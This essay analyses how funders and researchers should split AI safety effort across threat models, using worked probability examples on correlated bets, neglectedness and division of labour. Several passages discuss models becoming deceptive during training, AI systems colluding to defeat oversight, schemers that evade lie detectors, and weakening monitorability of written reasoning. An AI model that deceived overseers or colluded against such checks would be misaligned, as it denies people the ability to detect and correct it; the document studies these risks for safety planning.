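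Since 2023, Anthropic has become more open to outside checks but has weakened its commitment to stop development. It originally planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models, and to promise publicly not to develop models beyond a certain capability level unless it could meet safety standards. It has now begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, which should make it harder to miss or hide a danger. But Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, says the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, abandoned its commitments to slow or stop development unilaterally if it couldn't show the risks were under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as a plan the company can change at any time. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks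 every company should have to do.

In the earlier example, the combined chance that the company would recognise the danger and then stop had to be above 75%. Outside evaluators raise the chance of recognising it. The new policy probably lowers the chance of stopping, although Amodei points to times when Anthropic made real sacrifices, such as delaying the release of its Mythos model.

Whether the alarm works also depends on how others respond. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal to slow down, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would have to persuade the same governments to go further and prevent advanced AI altogether, perhaps using evidence from systems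 that still appeared to behave well.

### Stating the assumptions instead

Google DeepMind handles the uncertainty differently. In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which states the assumptions behind their plan. They expect powerful AI to come from current methods, and they don't expect progress to stop at human ability. They are unsure when it will arrive, so they favour safety measures that developers could apply soon. They think AI could speed up progress by doing AI research. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that capabilities won't jump sharply unless inputs such as computing power increase by a correspondingly large amount.

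The plan relies heavily on capabilities growing fairly smoothly, so that developers can test a safety measure on one system and correct it before a much more capable system arrives. If capabilities jump instead, a measure that passed every test could fail when it is first needed, and so could other measures that developers tested in the same way.

Anthropic's experimental approach depends on a similar assumption. In 2023, Olah expected "a bit of continuity", because even changes that look abrupt usually happen over a tenfold increase in computing power, but he didn't rule out extremely sudden ones. DeepMind's approach is no safer if the assumption is false, but it has the advantage that outsiders know what would count against it. If a new model showed a large jump in ability that its developers couldn't explain, DeepMind would have a stated reason to rethink its plan, whereas Anthropic could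 treat the same jump as evidence for a scenario it had already allowed for.

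## Bets that succeed or fail together

Two projects are correlated bets if the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely. For example, a sudden jump in capabilities could defeat several safety measures at once. Correlated bets usually depend on the same assumption, for instance that AI progress will be steady or that researchers at AI companies can read a model's reasoning.

An investor's fear of ruin, which Karnofsky thought a funder needn't share, is most reasonable when returns compound. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an imaginary stock that each year has a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless. Its average return is excellent, but someone who kept everything in it for a century would have less than a 1% chance of having any money left. A commenter replied that most charitable projects do good directly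 and don't produce money to reinvest. Someone answered in another comment that people and reputation do compound, which gives a movement a reason to avoid ruin but has little bearing on an individual grant.

A risk-neutral funder should care about correlation because success in research is often needed only once. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that often only one project adds value, since making the same discovery a second time adds nothing. Correlation doesn't change how many projects succeed on average, but it makes them more likely to succeed or fail together, so more of the successes are redundant and the funder more often ends up with none.

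### Five agendas and one assumption

Suppose a funder supports five research agendas for catching deliberately deceptive systems (model B). Each has a 20% chance of success, and one success would be enough. If the agendas are independent, they all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one works.

Now suppose all five depend on the same assumption, for example that people can recognise a model's aims in its internal activity. The funder thinks this is 40% likely. If it is true, each agenda has a 50% chance, independently of the others, and if it is false, they all fail. Each agenda still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 39%.

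More agendas of the same kind cannot raise that figure above 40%. A sixth would add only 0.6 percentage points. An independent agenda with a 5% chance of success would add 3.1 points, because the first five all fail 61% of the time.

| Agendas of the same kind already funded | Chance that at least one works | Gain from one more of the same kind | Chance an independent agenda needs to do as well |
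|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 points | 12.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 5 points | 7.1% |
| 3 | 35% | 2.5 points | 3.8% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 1.3 points | 2.0% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 0.6 points | 1.0% |

Correlation is one cause of the diminishing returns that justify splitting a budget, and it also affects where the money should go next. When returns on model B fall, the reason may be that the funded projects all rely on the same assumption about how to catch deceptive systems. In that case, a different approach to B could be a better use of money than moving to model A or C.

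A negatively correlated bet, which does best when the others fail, is better still. If an agenda had a 5% chance overall but could work only when the shared assumption was false, it would add the full 5 points. A commenter from Founders Pledge says its climate team looks for bets like this. Its climate fund supports faster decarbonisation and also removing carbon from the air, which matters more if decarbonisation goes badly. In AI safety, work on how governments could halt development is a similar bet, because a halt would matter most if technical research failed.

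### How threats and remedies combine

In the five-agenda example, one success was enough, and in the original three-model example, exactly one threat model was true. Neither assumption is safe in general, and the best split depends on which assumptions replace them.

Suppose two remedies each have a 50% chance of working. With its budget, a funder can raise one remedy's chance to 90% or both to 70%. The total gain is 40 percentage points either way, so diminishing returns don't affect the result.

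| How threats and remedies combine | Both at 70% | One at 90%, the other at 50% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both threats are real, and each needs its own remedy | 49% | 45% | Spread |
| Only one threat is real, at even odds | 70% | 70% | Tie |
| There is one threat, and either remedy is enough | 91% | 95% | Concentrate |

When both remedies have to work, the less reliable one limits the result, so improving the weaker one helps more. When either is enough, a second remedy adds little if the first is very reliable. The tie in the middle row depends on the two threats being equally likely. If one were even slightly more likely, the funder should put everything into the remedy for that threat, just as the funder with constant returns put all $100 million into model B.

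The percentages in the top and bottom rows also assume that the two remedies are independent. Suppose instead that they are as correlated as possible, so that whenever the less reliable one works, the other does too. If both have to work, spreading gives 70% and concentrating 50%. If either is enough, spreading gives 70% and concentrating 90%. Correlation therefore helps when society needs every remedy to work, because the successes come together, but does harm when the remedies are meant as backups for one another.

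Flawed training goals, deliberate deception and gradual loss of influence could all turn out to be real threats, each needing its own remedy. This strengthens the case for spreading money across threat models. Within one threat model, any one of several remedies might be enough, which favours concentrating money on the most promising one, as long as more money keeps improving it.

That condition often fails. If the whole budget could raise one remedy only to 80%, rather than 90%, spreading would do better in all three rows: 49% against 40% when both remedies are necessary, 70% against 65% when one threat is real, and 91% against 90% when either remedy is enough. The same condition explains why looking for a different agenda made sense in the earlier example. If doubling the money for a single agenda raised its chance of working from 20% to 40%, doubling would be better than adding an independent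 agenda, which would give a 36% chance that at least one works. But doubling the money rarely doubles the chance once an agenda has the staff and computing power it needs.

### Evidence that safety techniques share weaknesses

AI developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections so that people stay safe if some of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit depends on whether the protections fail together. Ten independent protections that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and a single protection with a 1% failure rate would be safer. Weaker correlation can also remove most of the benefit. If there were a 1% chance of a condition that defeated all ten, the overall risk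 would be about 1%.

Dung and Mai used the existing literature to work out which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback: RLHF, RLAIF (which uses AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI) and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. A fourth is debate between AI systems.

In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and developers train a better system on the combined result. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns inside a network that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

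| Condition | Techniques that it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the cost in money or performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Systems become deceptive early in training | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
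| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work isn't much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate |
| A model learns good behaviour that breaks down outside training | All except Scientist AI |

The table leaves out three cases that Dung and Mai marked as unclear. The three feedback techniques, which are the easiest to add to current models, share almost all their weaknesses. RLHF differs from the other two only in being safe from collusion, because no AI system gives the feedback. A company that used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. If model B is right and systems become deceptive early, all three could fail together, along with representation engineering.

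Debate and representation engineering overlap much less, since only the last condition threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining the two, although they knew of no highly capable general system trained with debate. Scientist AI and iterated amplification also share few weaknesses with the cheap techniques, but they would be expensive or less capable. Dung and Mai doubt that companies would accept either drawback and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

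These findings come from argument, not experiments, and some of the judgements are shaky. For example, Dung and Mai list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The number of weaknesses two techniques share also doesn't show how correlated their failures are, since they could share six that are very unlikely to matter or just one that is almost certain to matter. A funder can use the comparison to find techniques that might fail for different reasons, but it doesn't give probabilities. Dung and Mai call it exploratory, and they left out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising additions to the techniques they studied.

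Software engineers have measured shared failure directly. They had hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for the same anti-missile problem and were told not to discuss it. In 1984, the researchers ran each program on a million test cases.

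Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 test cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. The programmers had not copied each other, but they had misunderstood some hard parts of the problem in similar ways.

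Knight and Leveson concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that they are useless. They also tested only one small problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. But if separate teams make the same mistakes in geometry, a funder shouldn't assume that the mistakes separate AI safety teams make about deception will differ.

AI systems that check one another seem to have this weakness too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than the others, and better models may choose it for that reason. *Great Models Think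 Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capabilities grow, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. This is awkward for RLAIF, debate and automated audits, because people will most want to rely on AI checkers when the models are too capable for people to check.

### Written reasoning as a shared assumption

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI uses written reasoning to watch its agents at work, and has said that it also helped researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Hubinger's view that misaligned models have been easy to catch so far also relies on written reasoning.

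In 2026 this assumption became less dependable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each disclosed that newer models' reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a model released in September concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond written reasoning. It also reports that the new model is better aligned than the one before. Weaker monitoring makes bad behaviour easier to miss, but it doesn't mean that models are behaving worse.

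When a funder's agendas share an assumption, losing confidence in it can greatly lower the chance that any of them works. Suppose the five agendas all depend on readable reasoning, and the funder's credence that it will remain readable drops from 40% to 20%. The chance that at least one agenda works falls from 39% to 19%. If only one of five independent agendas had depended on it, the same drop in credence would have lowered the chance from 67% to 63%.

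### Uncorrelated bets when time is short

A funder that has decades can tolerate some correlation because it can learn from failures. If all five agendas failed, the funder's credence in their shared assumption should fall from 40% to 2%, and the next grants could go to something else. If powerful AI is only two or three years away, the funder has to choose most of the portfolio before learning which assumptions are wrong. Short timelines are therefore a reason to back several assumptions at once.

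Advocates of uncorrelated bets also argue that when money for AI safety was scarce, the main danger was funding the wrong projects. Now that there is much more money, they worry that funders will miss whole categories of useful work because the proposals don't fit the usual criteria. They want funders to try many small, dissimilar projects, review them after six to twelve months and expand those that do unexpectedly well. The projects should rest on different standards of evidence and different views of the problem. For example, someone who sees AI risk as partly a failure of democracy might fund citizens' assemblies, which a technical safety programme would probably never consider.

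A model by Dasgupta and Maskin gives some theoretical support to the claim that researchers crowd together. In the model, two teams race to make a discovery and the winner takes all the credit. If one team moves to a less similar approach, its rival becomes more likely to succeed when the first team fails. Society benefits from that, but the team that moved gets nothing for it, so both teams choose approaches that are more similar than would be best for society. Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative, and their model is about firms competing for a prize. It applies to AI safety to the extent that researchers there also compete to publish first.

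However, short timelines also make the experiments less useful. If a project takes a year to show promise and powerful AI arrives the year after, there is little time to expand it. This problem is worst for unfamiliar approaches, which tend to start without trained staff, established methods or agreed tests. A funder who expects powerful AI soon has good reason to fund projects that rest on different assumptions, but should prefer alternatives that could be ready in time.

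It is also hard to know whether two bets are independent. Knight and Leveson could measure joint failures because they had a million test cases and a trusted program to supply the right answers. A funder sees each research agenda succeed or fail once, often years later, and has to estimate the correlation from arguments. The error can be large. If the agenda with a 5% chance turned out to need the same assumption as the other five, it would add less than 0.2 points instead of 3.1.

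*Uncorrelated Bets* suggests asking what belief all of a funder's bets share. It applies this check to the Founders Pledge climate fund and notes that all the fund's grants aimed to reach net zero emissions, while none helped people adapt to a hotter world. Founders Pledge replied that adaptation probably isn't particularly neglected. So a shared belief isn't enough reason to hedge, since the alternative also has to be worth funding.

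An approach may be unusual because it is weak. Researchers who know a field well have often considered the neglected ideas and rejected them for good reasons. Dasgupta and Maskin assume in their model that projects cost more, or are less likely to succeed, the further they are from the conventional approach. They still conclude that researchers choose projects that are too similar, but under their assumptions the best portfolio doesn't consist of the most unusual projects.

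How much this matters depends on how weak the unusual ideas are and how well a funder can pick among them. After five agendas of the same kind, an independent one needs only about a 1% chance of success to be worth more than a sixth of that kind. But suppose one in ten unusual proposals has a 5% chance of success and the rest have none. A funder who couldn't tell them apart would get an average chance of 0.5% per grant, which would add 0.3 points, half as much as the conventional sixth agenda. To do better than the sixth agenda, the funder would have to give more than one in five of the unusual grants to proposals with the 5% chance.

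## Neglectedness and what others already fund

The earlier splits of the $100 million assumed that nobody else was spending anything. A dollar does the same good whoever gives it. If others already spend $100 million on flawed training goals (model A), this funder's first dollar for A comes on top of that $100 million, and others have probably already funded the best opportunities. The funder should therefore equalise marginal returns using the whole field's spending on each threat model, not just its own.

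Neglectedness is how little others already spend on a problem compared with what it could usefully absorb. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours considers a problem's neglectedness, size and solvability. For example, it ranks pandemics above climate change partly because philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on preventing pandemics and $6–10 billion on climate change.

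### The three-model example with other people's money

Suppose others have spent $100 million on threat model A, $90 million on deliberate deception (B) and $10 million on gradual loss of influence (C). If returns are logarithmic, the good done by the next million dollars spent on a threat model is roughly that model's weight (credence times value) divided by the millions already spent on it.

| Threat model | Weight | Others spend | Return on the next million | New money | Field total |
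|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | $100m | 0.005 | $0 | $100m |
| B | 1.40 | $90m | 0.016 | $61m | $151m |
| C | 0.45 | $10m | 0.045 | $39m | $49m |

The next $1 million does almost three times as much good on C as on B, so the funder should start with C. After the funder gives C $19 million, the field's total on C is $29 million and its return has fallen to match B's. The funder should then split the remaining $81 million between B and C in the ratio of their weights, 1.40 to 0.45, which keeps their returns equal. B gets $61 million and C gets another $20 million, which brings the funder's spending on C to $39 million. Both returns end at about 0.009, still well above A's 0.005, so the funder should give nothing to A.

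One can check this by imagining that the funder controlled all $300 million. The best split would be $64 million for A, $179 million for B and $57 million for C. Others have already spent $36 million more than that on A, and the funder can't take it back, so the best it can do is divide its own money between B and C.

If others spent nothing, the funder would give $21 million to A, $60 million to B and $19 million to C. Accounting for what others spend hardly changes B's share, but the money that would have gone to A goes to C instead. A funder who ignored that spending would do about 10% less good with its $100 million.

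Neglectedness matters less when returns diminish more slowly. Under square-root returns, the same funder should give nothing to A, $91 million to B and $9 million to C, so C gets only slightly more than the $8 million it would get if others spent nothing. With constant returns, the funder should give everything to B, whatever others spend.

The funder also has to avoid counting the same fact twice. Work on A had a value of only 1 partly because companies would fix many visible errors without a donor's help. If the $100 million that others spend on A includes those companies' work, that work has lowered A's priority twice. If A's value would be 2 without that discount, A should get about $5 million, B about $57 million and C about $37 million, so the correction makes little difference here.

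### Covering assumptions that nobody else explores

Victoria Krakovna made an early version of this argument for AI safety in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017). She pointed out that researchers were trying to make future systems safe without knowing how those systems would work. If teams started from different assumptions, it was more likely that at least some would be right. A line of research was therefore worthwhile if it helped cover the range of reasonable assumptions.

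Krakovna's example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which tried to derive the properties of safe systems from first principles. Researchers at companies tended to assume that future AI would resemble current AI, so they tested current systems. She acknowledged that MIRI's research was controversial, but thought it valuable because no other group shared its combination of assumptions.

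She also listed assumptions she considered relatively neglected: that future AI might be only moderately similar to current systems, use less popular algorithms, or consist of many separately trained parts that check one another. Some problems needed a different style of research. Work on stopping AI systems from gaming their rewards was mostly abstract and needed more experiments, while work on avoiding harmful side effects needed a clearer definition of a side effect.

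This argument is based on the number of assumptions explored, not the dollars spent on each, and probability matters only in that the assumptions must be reasonable. That is close to correct under logarithmic returns, where every option gets some funding. But if the marginal return on the first dollar is finite, an unlikely assumption may deserve no funding even when nobody else is exploring it.

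Krakovna suggested that grantmakers could screen proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery. A lottery would stop grantmakers from favouring proposals that share their assumptions, but it wouldn't correct for the applicants' assumptions. If 60 of 100 good proposals studied language models, about 60% of the grants would go to research on language models.

The field has since moved towards studying current systems. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts technical staff by type of research, and its largest categories are mostly experimental work, language model safety and interpretability. It reports that MIRI's technical research closed in 2024 and lists the organisation's remaining five staff under advocacy. Of about 600 technical staff, eight work at the other groups in MIRI's old category, agent foundations.

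By Krakovna's standard, MIRI's assumptions are now even more neglected. But the shift may be a reasonable response to evidence, since experiments on current models are more useful if powerful AI will come from current methods, as Google DeepMind expects. Krakovna's list of neglected assumptions didn't include large language models, which is a reason to take seriously her advice to look out for unknown unknowns.

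### Where people and money go

There appears to be no reliable record of which threat models each AI safety organisation works on. The best public sources count people by organisation or type of research, and money by funder.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 100. It counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These four companies employ about 15% of the technical total.

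These numbers are rough because the count relies on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and a final intuitive guess. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the estimates for past years had risen when the count was updated, and suggested that the true current total might be 50–100% higher. That would put technical staff at 900 to 1,200, which fits 80,000 Hours' estimate of around 1,000 people working on alignment and control.

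The totals also depend on what counts as safety work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", or adjusting a model's outputs through training. Most of them work at AI companies, on the teams that turn a raw model into a product. The estimate for this one category is more than five times the 90 company staff in the other count.

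The figures in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety give a rough picture by threat model if one sorts its research agendas by description. The sorting below is an inference, and the same person may appear under several agendas.

| Threat model | Agendas that bear on it most directly | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| A | Iterative alignment | Over 500 |
| A | Making reinforcement learning safer | 20–70 |
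| B | Seven agendas, including lie detectors, tests for scheming and ways to use untrusted models safely | 115–430 |
| C | Treating institutions, economies and cultures as things to align | 5–10 |

The last row is too low because the reviewers left out policy and indirect risks, where most work on C would fall. 80,000 Hours says only tens of people work on many AI risks other than alignment and control. In its profile of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, 80,000 Hours lists four organisations where someone might research the problem, all of which also do other work.

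Even such rough counts can be useful. Suppose 30 people work on C and the returns to staff are logarithmic. With the example's weights, the next person would do slightly more good on C than on B if 115 people worked on B, and almost five times as much if 430 did. B would be the better choice only if its staff count were near the bottom of its range and C had more people than supposed, for example 115 on B and more than 37 on C.

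Money is harder to trace. The figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $570 million from the main philanthropic funders in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and neither includes what companies spend on their own safety teams. If funding grows that quickly, a funder who judges neglectedness by last year's spending could back a threat model just as several others start funding it.

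The bulletin describes each funder's interests but doesn't break down their funding by threat model. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies the organisations one fund supported and finds 86% of its money went to AI, but doesn't group the AI organisations by the risks they work on.

Coefficient Giving believes that people are scarcer than promising projects. If so, headcounts may be a better guide to neglectedness than funding. A large grant for one area might then mainly move researchers from another, and the funder would have to subtract what they would have achieved there from the grant's benefits.

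### Why a map by threat model is hard to make

The closest thing to such a map is Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), which matches research agendas to 13 problems in alignment. It lists 29 agendas that could help if a system's learned goals fail in new situations, and 26 that could help if a superintelligence can fool its human supervisors. Only four address the fairness of the transition to powerful AI, including the danger of concentrated power. None addresses the problem that a plan for averting catastrophe might be too complex for people to understand.

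However, counting agendas doesn't measure effort. In the review, a theoretical agenda with three people counts the same as the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, which has 100 to 200. The staff estimates are also vague. For example, the range for work on using untrusted models safely is 5 to 50 people.

The larger difficulty is that one project can serve several threat models. About 70 agendas have 128 matches to the 13 problems, so the average agenda addresses almost two. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), the same tools could detect hidden goals, which would help with B, or a tendency to misbehave broadly after narrow training, which is closer to A. The review estimates that 30 to 60 people work on pragmatic interpretability. Counting them all under A would make B look more neglected than it is, while splitting them equally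 between A and B would understate their contribution to each.

The choice affects the best split. If $30 million of what others spend on A were equally useful against B, others would in effect be spending $120 million on B. The funder should then give B $54 million instead of $61 million, and C $46 million instead of $39 million.

According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the matches are best guesses and the review uses only public information. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. A commenter who appears to work at AE Studio, a company whose research agenda is in the review, reported that the company's listed outputs had invented titles. A funder could get better information by asking applicants which threat models their work would help with and what would have to be true for it to help.

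### When low spending is a poor guide

A problem can be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it. 80,000 Hours gives the possible lack of good solutions as one reason not to prioritise gradual disempowerment. In the example, halving the value of work on C would cut its grant from $39 million to $18 million. C would get nothing only if that value fell from 3 to below 0.5. So doubts about C's tractability should reduce its grant well before they eliminate it.

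Neglect can be evidence that a problem is unpromising, depending on why people have stayed away. Suppose a funder thinks there is an even chance that research on C is promising. If a promising field had a 40% chance of staying this small and an unpromising one had an 80% chance, the field's small size should lower the funder's credence from 50% to 33%. But if the field would probably stay small whether or not it was promising, its size is little evidence either way. This is plausible for C, because companies that gain from replacing people have no reason to pay for research on preventing it. It is also easier to publish research on problems that already have clear questions and methods, and C has few of either.

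MIRI's withdrawal from technical research made its old approach more neglected, but it is also some evidence against the approach, because the people who knew it best abandoned it. A funder should find out why MIRI stopped before treating the gap as an opportunity. A group's withdrawal is a reason to stay away if the group concluded that its methods can't work, but not if it only ran short of time or staff.

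A whole field, like a single project, can have a minimum size below which it produces no results. For C, this might mean having enough economists, political scientists and AI researchers to agree on measures of human influence and collect the data. If that took $40 million in total, the $10 million that others spend would be achieving nothing yet. The $39 million that the example recommends would bring the total to $49 million, enough to start getting results. A funder who ignored the others would give C only $19 million, bringing the total to $29 million, and all of it would be wasted.

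When a field needs a minimum amount of funding to make progress, spending by others makes the next dollar more useful until the field reaches that threshold. A funder with only $5 million to give should then prefer a field that is $5 million short of the threshold to one that is $30 million short, even though the second is more neglected. The threshold is hard to identify. In a discussion of how many people AI safety needs, commenters on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* mentioned both the Apollo programme, which involved about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which one person discovered.

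Spending can also be high but aimed at a different version of the problem. More than 500 people work on iterative alignment, which makes AI safety look well staffed, but a competent schemer would do well in the training they use and keep its aims. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) describes a cheaper technique, steering a model's internal activity without retraining it. Its theory of change assumes that models haven't developed internal optimisers with goals of their own, and that they would find it hard to deceive people without practice. If B is right, those assumptions may be false, so funding for steering shouldn't count as funding for work on B.

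Even work labelled "deception" may miss B. Some lie detectors look for an intention to deceive, but others only check whether a model says something it believes to be false, so they would miss a schemer that tells the truth and waits. Similarly, *New 80k problem profile* praises recent research on AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment and a related economic threat, but points out that each covers only some of the ways power could become concentrated. Counting all of this research as work on C would make C look less neglected than it is.

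Suppose $60 million of the $90 million that others spend on B goes to detecting the simpler kind of lie and would do nothing against a schemer. Only $30 million of that spending then addresses B, so the funder should give B $76 million instead of $61 million, and give C $24 million. A funder who relied on the label would give B $15 million too little.

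## When a field should spread and a person should specialise

Given what others already spend, the funder with $100 million should divide it between deliberate deception (B) and gradual loss of influence (C). A donor with $1,000 and the same beliefs should give all of it to C, and a researcher with one career will usually do the most good on a single threat model. A field can do best with effort on several threat models even when almost every member does best on one, as long as the members specialise in different ones. That is hard to achieve when nobody assigns the work.

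### Why a small donor should pick one charity

Landsburg (1997), in *Giving your all*, argued that people who make ordinary charitable gifts should choose one charity and give it everything. In his example, someone who gives $100 to CARE, which fights hunger, rather than to the American Cancer Society has judged that the money will do more good there. If this donor then learned that a stranger had also given CARE $100, that would be no reason to switch to the cancer charity, because hunger would be almost as large a problem as before. The donor's own first $100 changed the problem just as little, so the next $100 should go to CARE too.

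Landsburg, an economist, recommends the opposite for savings. In a passage quoted in *Charitable Diversity* (2007), he explains that buying Microsoft shares makes a serious dent in the problem of owning too few technology shares, so the investor can move on to other goals. An ordinary gift is too small to make a serious dent in world hunger, so a donor doesn't have the same reason to move on.

*The one charity theorem* argues mathematically that if the good done depends smoothly on how much each charity receives, returns are practically constant across a small enough gift, so the donor does the most good by giving everything to the charity with the highest marginal return. In the earlier example, the next dollar does almost three times as much good at C as at B. Adding $1,000 to the $10 million that others spend on C lowers C's marginal return by only about 0.01%, so the whole gift should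 go to C.

Being unsure which charity is best doesn't give a risk-neutral donor a reason to split a gift, because splitting still moves money from the better guess to the worse one. *Philanthropic diversification* notes that this argument fails when the gift is very large or the charity very small.

Adding one researcher to a field affects marginal returns more than a $1,000 gift does. Under logarithmic returns, the eleventh person to work on a threat model lowers the return for the next person by about 9%. That is still small compared with a threefold difference in returns between threat models. Researchers also have to learn a subject before they can contribute to it, which is another reason to specialise. Someone who has ten years to give and needs two years to become useful in any area would have eight useful years if they chose one area, but only four in total if they chose three.

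### Ten researchers and two approaches

If everyone specialises, the field's portfolio depends on who chooses what. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether sensible individual choices could produce a bad division of work. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agreed that X-ray crystallography was more likely to succeed than building models by guesswork, so they all used X-rays, and they still had not found the structure.

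Suppose ten researchers want to catch deceptive AI systems and have two rival approaches, X and Y. There is a 60% chance that X is right, a 30% chance that Y is, and a 10% chance that neither is. If an approach is right, each person who works on it halves the chance of missing the answer. With n people working on it, X therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), and Y with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ).

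If all ten work on X, the field succeeds 60% of the time. Moving one person to Y raises that to 75%, moving two raises it to 82%, and moving four or five raises it to 87%. Kitcher gives a general formula for such cases. If N people are available, the approaches have chances p₁ and p₂ of being right, and n people realise a fraction 1 − e^(−kn) of an approach's chance, the best number to put on the first approach is

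(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Here k is ln 2, which gives 5.5, so five and six do equally well.

The gain from spreading is large because the returns to extra people fall quickly. If each person reduced the chance of missing the answer by a tenth instead of half, the best split, eight people on X and two on Y, would succeed 40% of the time, compared with 39% if everyone worked on X. A field that is far too small for its problem therefore gains little from spreading.

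Kitcher also considers a field that has to decide which of two theories to build on. Suppose committing everyone to the likelier theory is worth +1 if that theory is true and −1 if it is false. Splitting up has a 50% chance of settling the question, which is worth 0.8, and is worth nothing otherwise, so its average value is 0.4. The average value of committing is the difference between the two theories' probabilities, so the field should commit only if it gives the likelier theory more than 70%.

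No one has to organise the 87% split if each researcher asks where they would add most to the field's chance of success. With everyone else on X, a tenth researcher would add only 0.06 percentage points by joining them, but 15 points by working on Y. Asking which approach is more likely to be right sends everyone to X. So does asking where one is most likely to be on the successful team, because the tenth researcher has a 60% chance of that on X and a 15% chance alone on Y.

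Suppose the ten choose in turn, each going where they would add the most. The first researcher would add 30 points on X or 15 on Y, so they choose X. The next would add 15 points on either. If the rest choose the same way, five or six end up on X, which is the best split.

Kitcher doubted that real scientists would be so selfless, so he also considered scientists who only wanted a prize. If an approach succeeds, each person working on it has an equal chance of winning. With all ten on X, each has a 6% chance, and someone who left for Y would have 15%. People keep leaving until seven are on X and three are on Y. The field then succeeds 86% of the time, almost as often as it would if everyone were perfectly altruistic.

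Both kinds of researcher can get stuck if an approach needs several people before it works. If Y had no chance with fewer than three people, nobody would gain by moving there alone, although three moving together would raise the field's chance from 60% to 86%. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this, because when a director switches approach, the students switch too.

### What keeps researchers together

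Researchers can't work out where they would add the most unless they know what everyone else is doing. If all ten learned that nobody was working on Y and switched to it on the same day, the field's chance of success would fall to 30%. Counts of people working on each AI threat model are rough and often a year old, so too many newcomers could likewise choose the same neglected one.

However, a field can do well without good information if its members choose independently.

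| How the ten researchers choose | Average chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|
| All follow the shared belief that X is likelier | 60% |
| Two mentors form separate convictions, and five students follow each | 69% |
| Each follows a separate conviction, with a two-thirds chance of favouring X | 84% |
| Each tosses a coin | 85% |
| Each goes where the chance of a prize is highest | 86% |
| Each goes where they add the most, choosing in turn | 87% |

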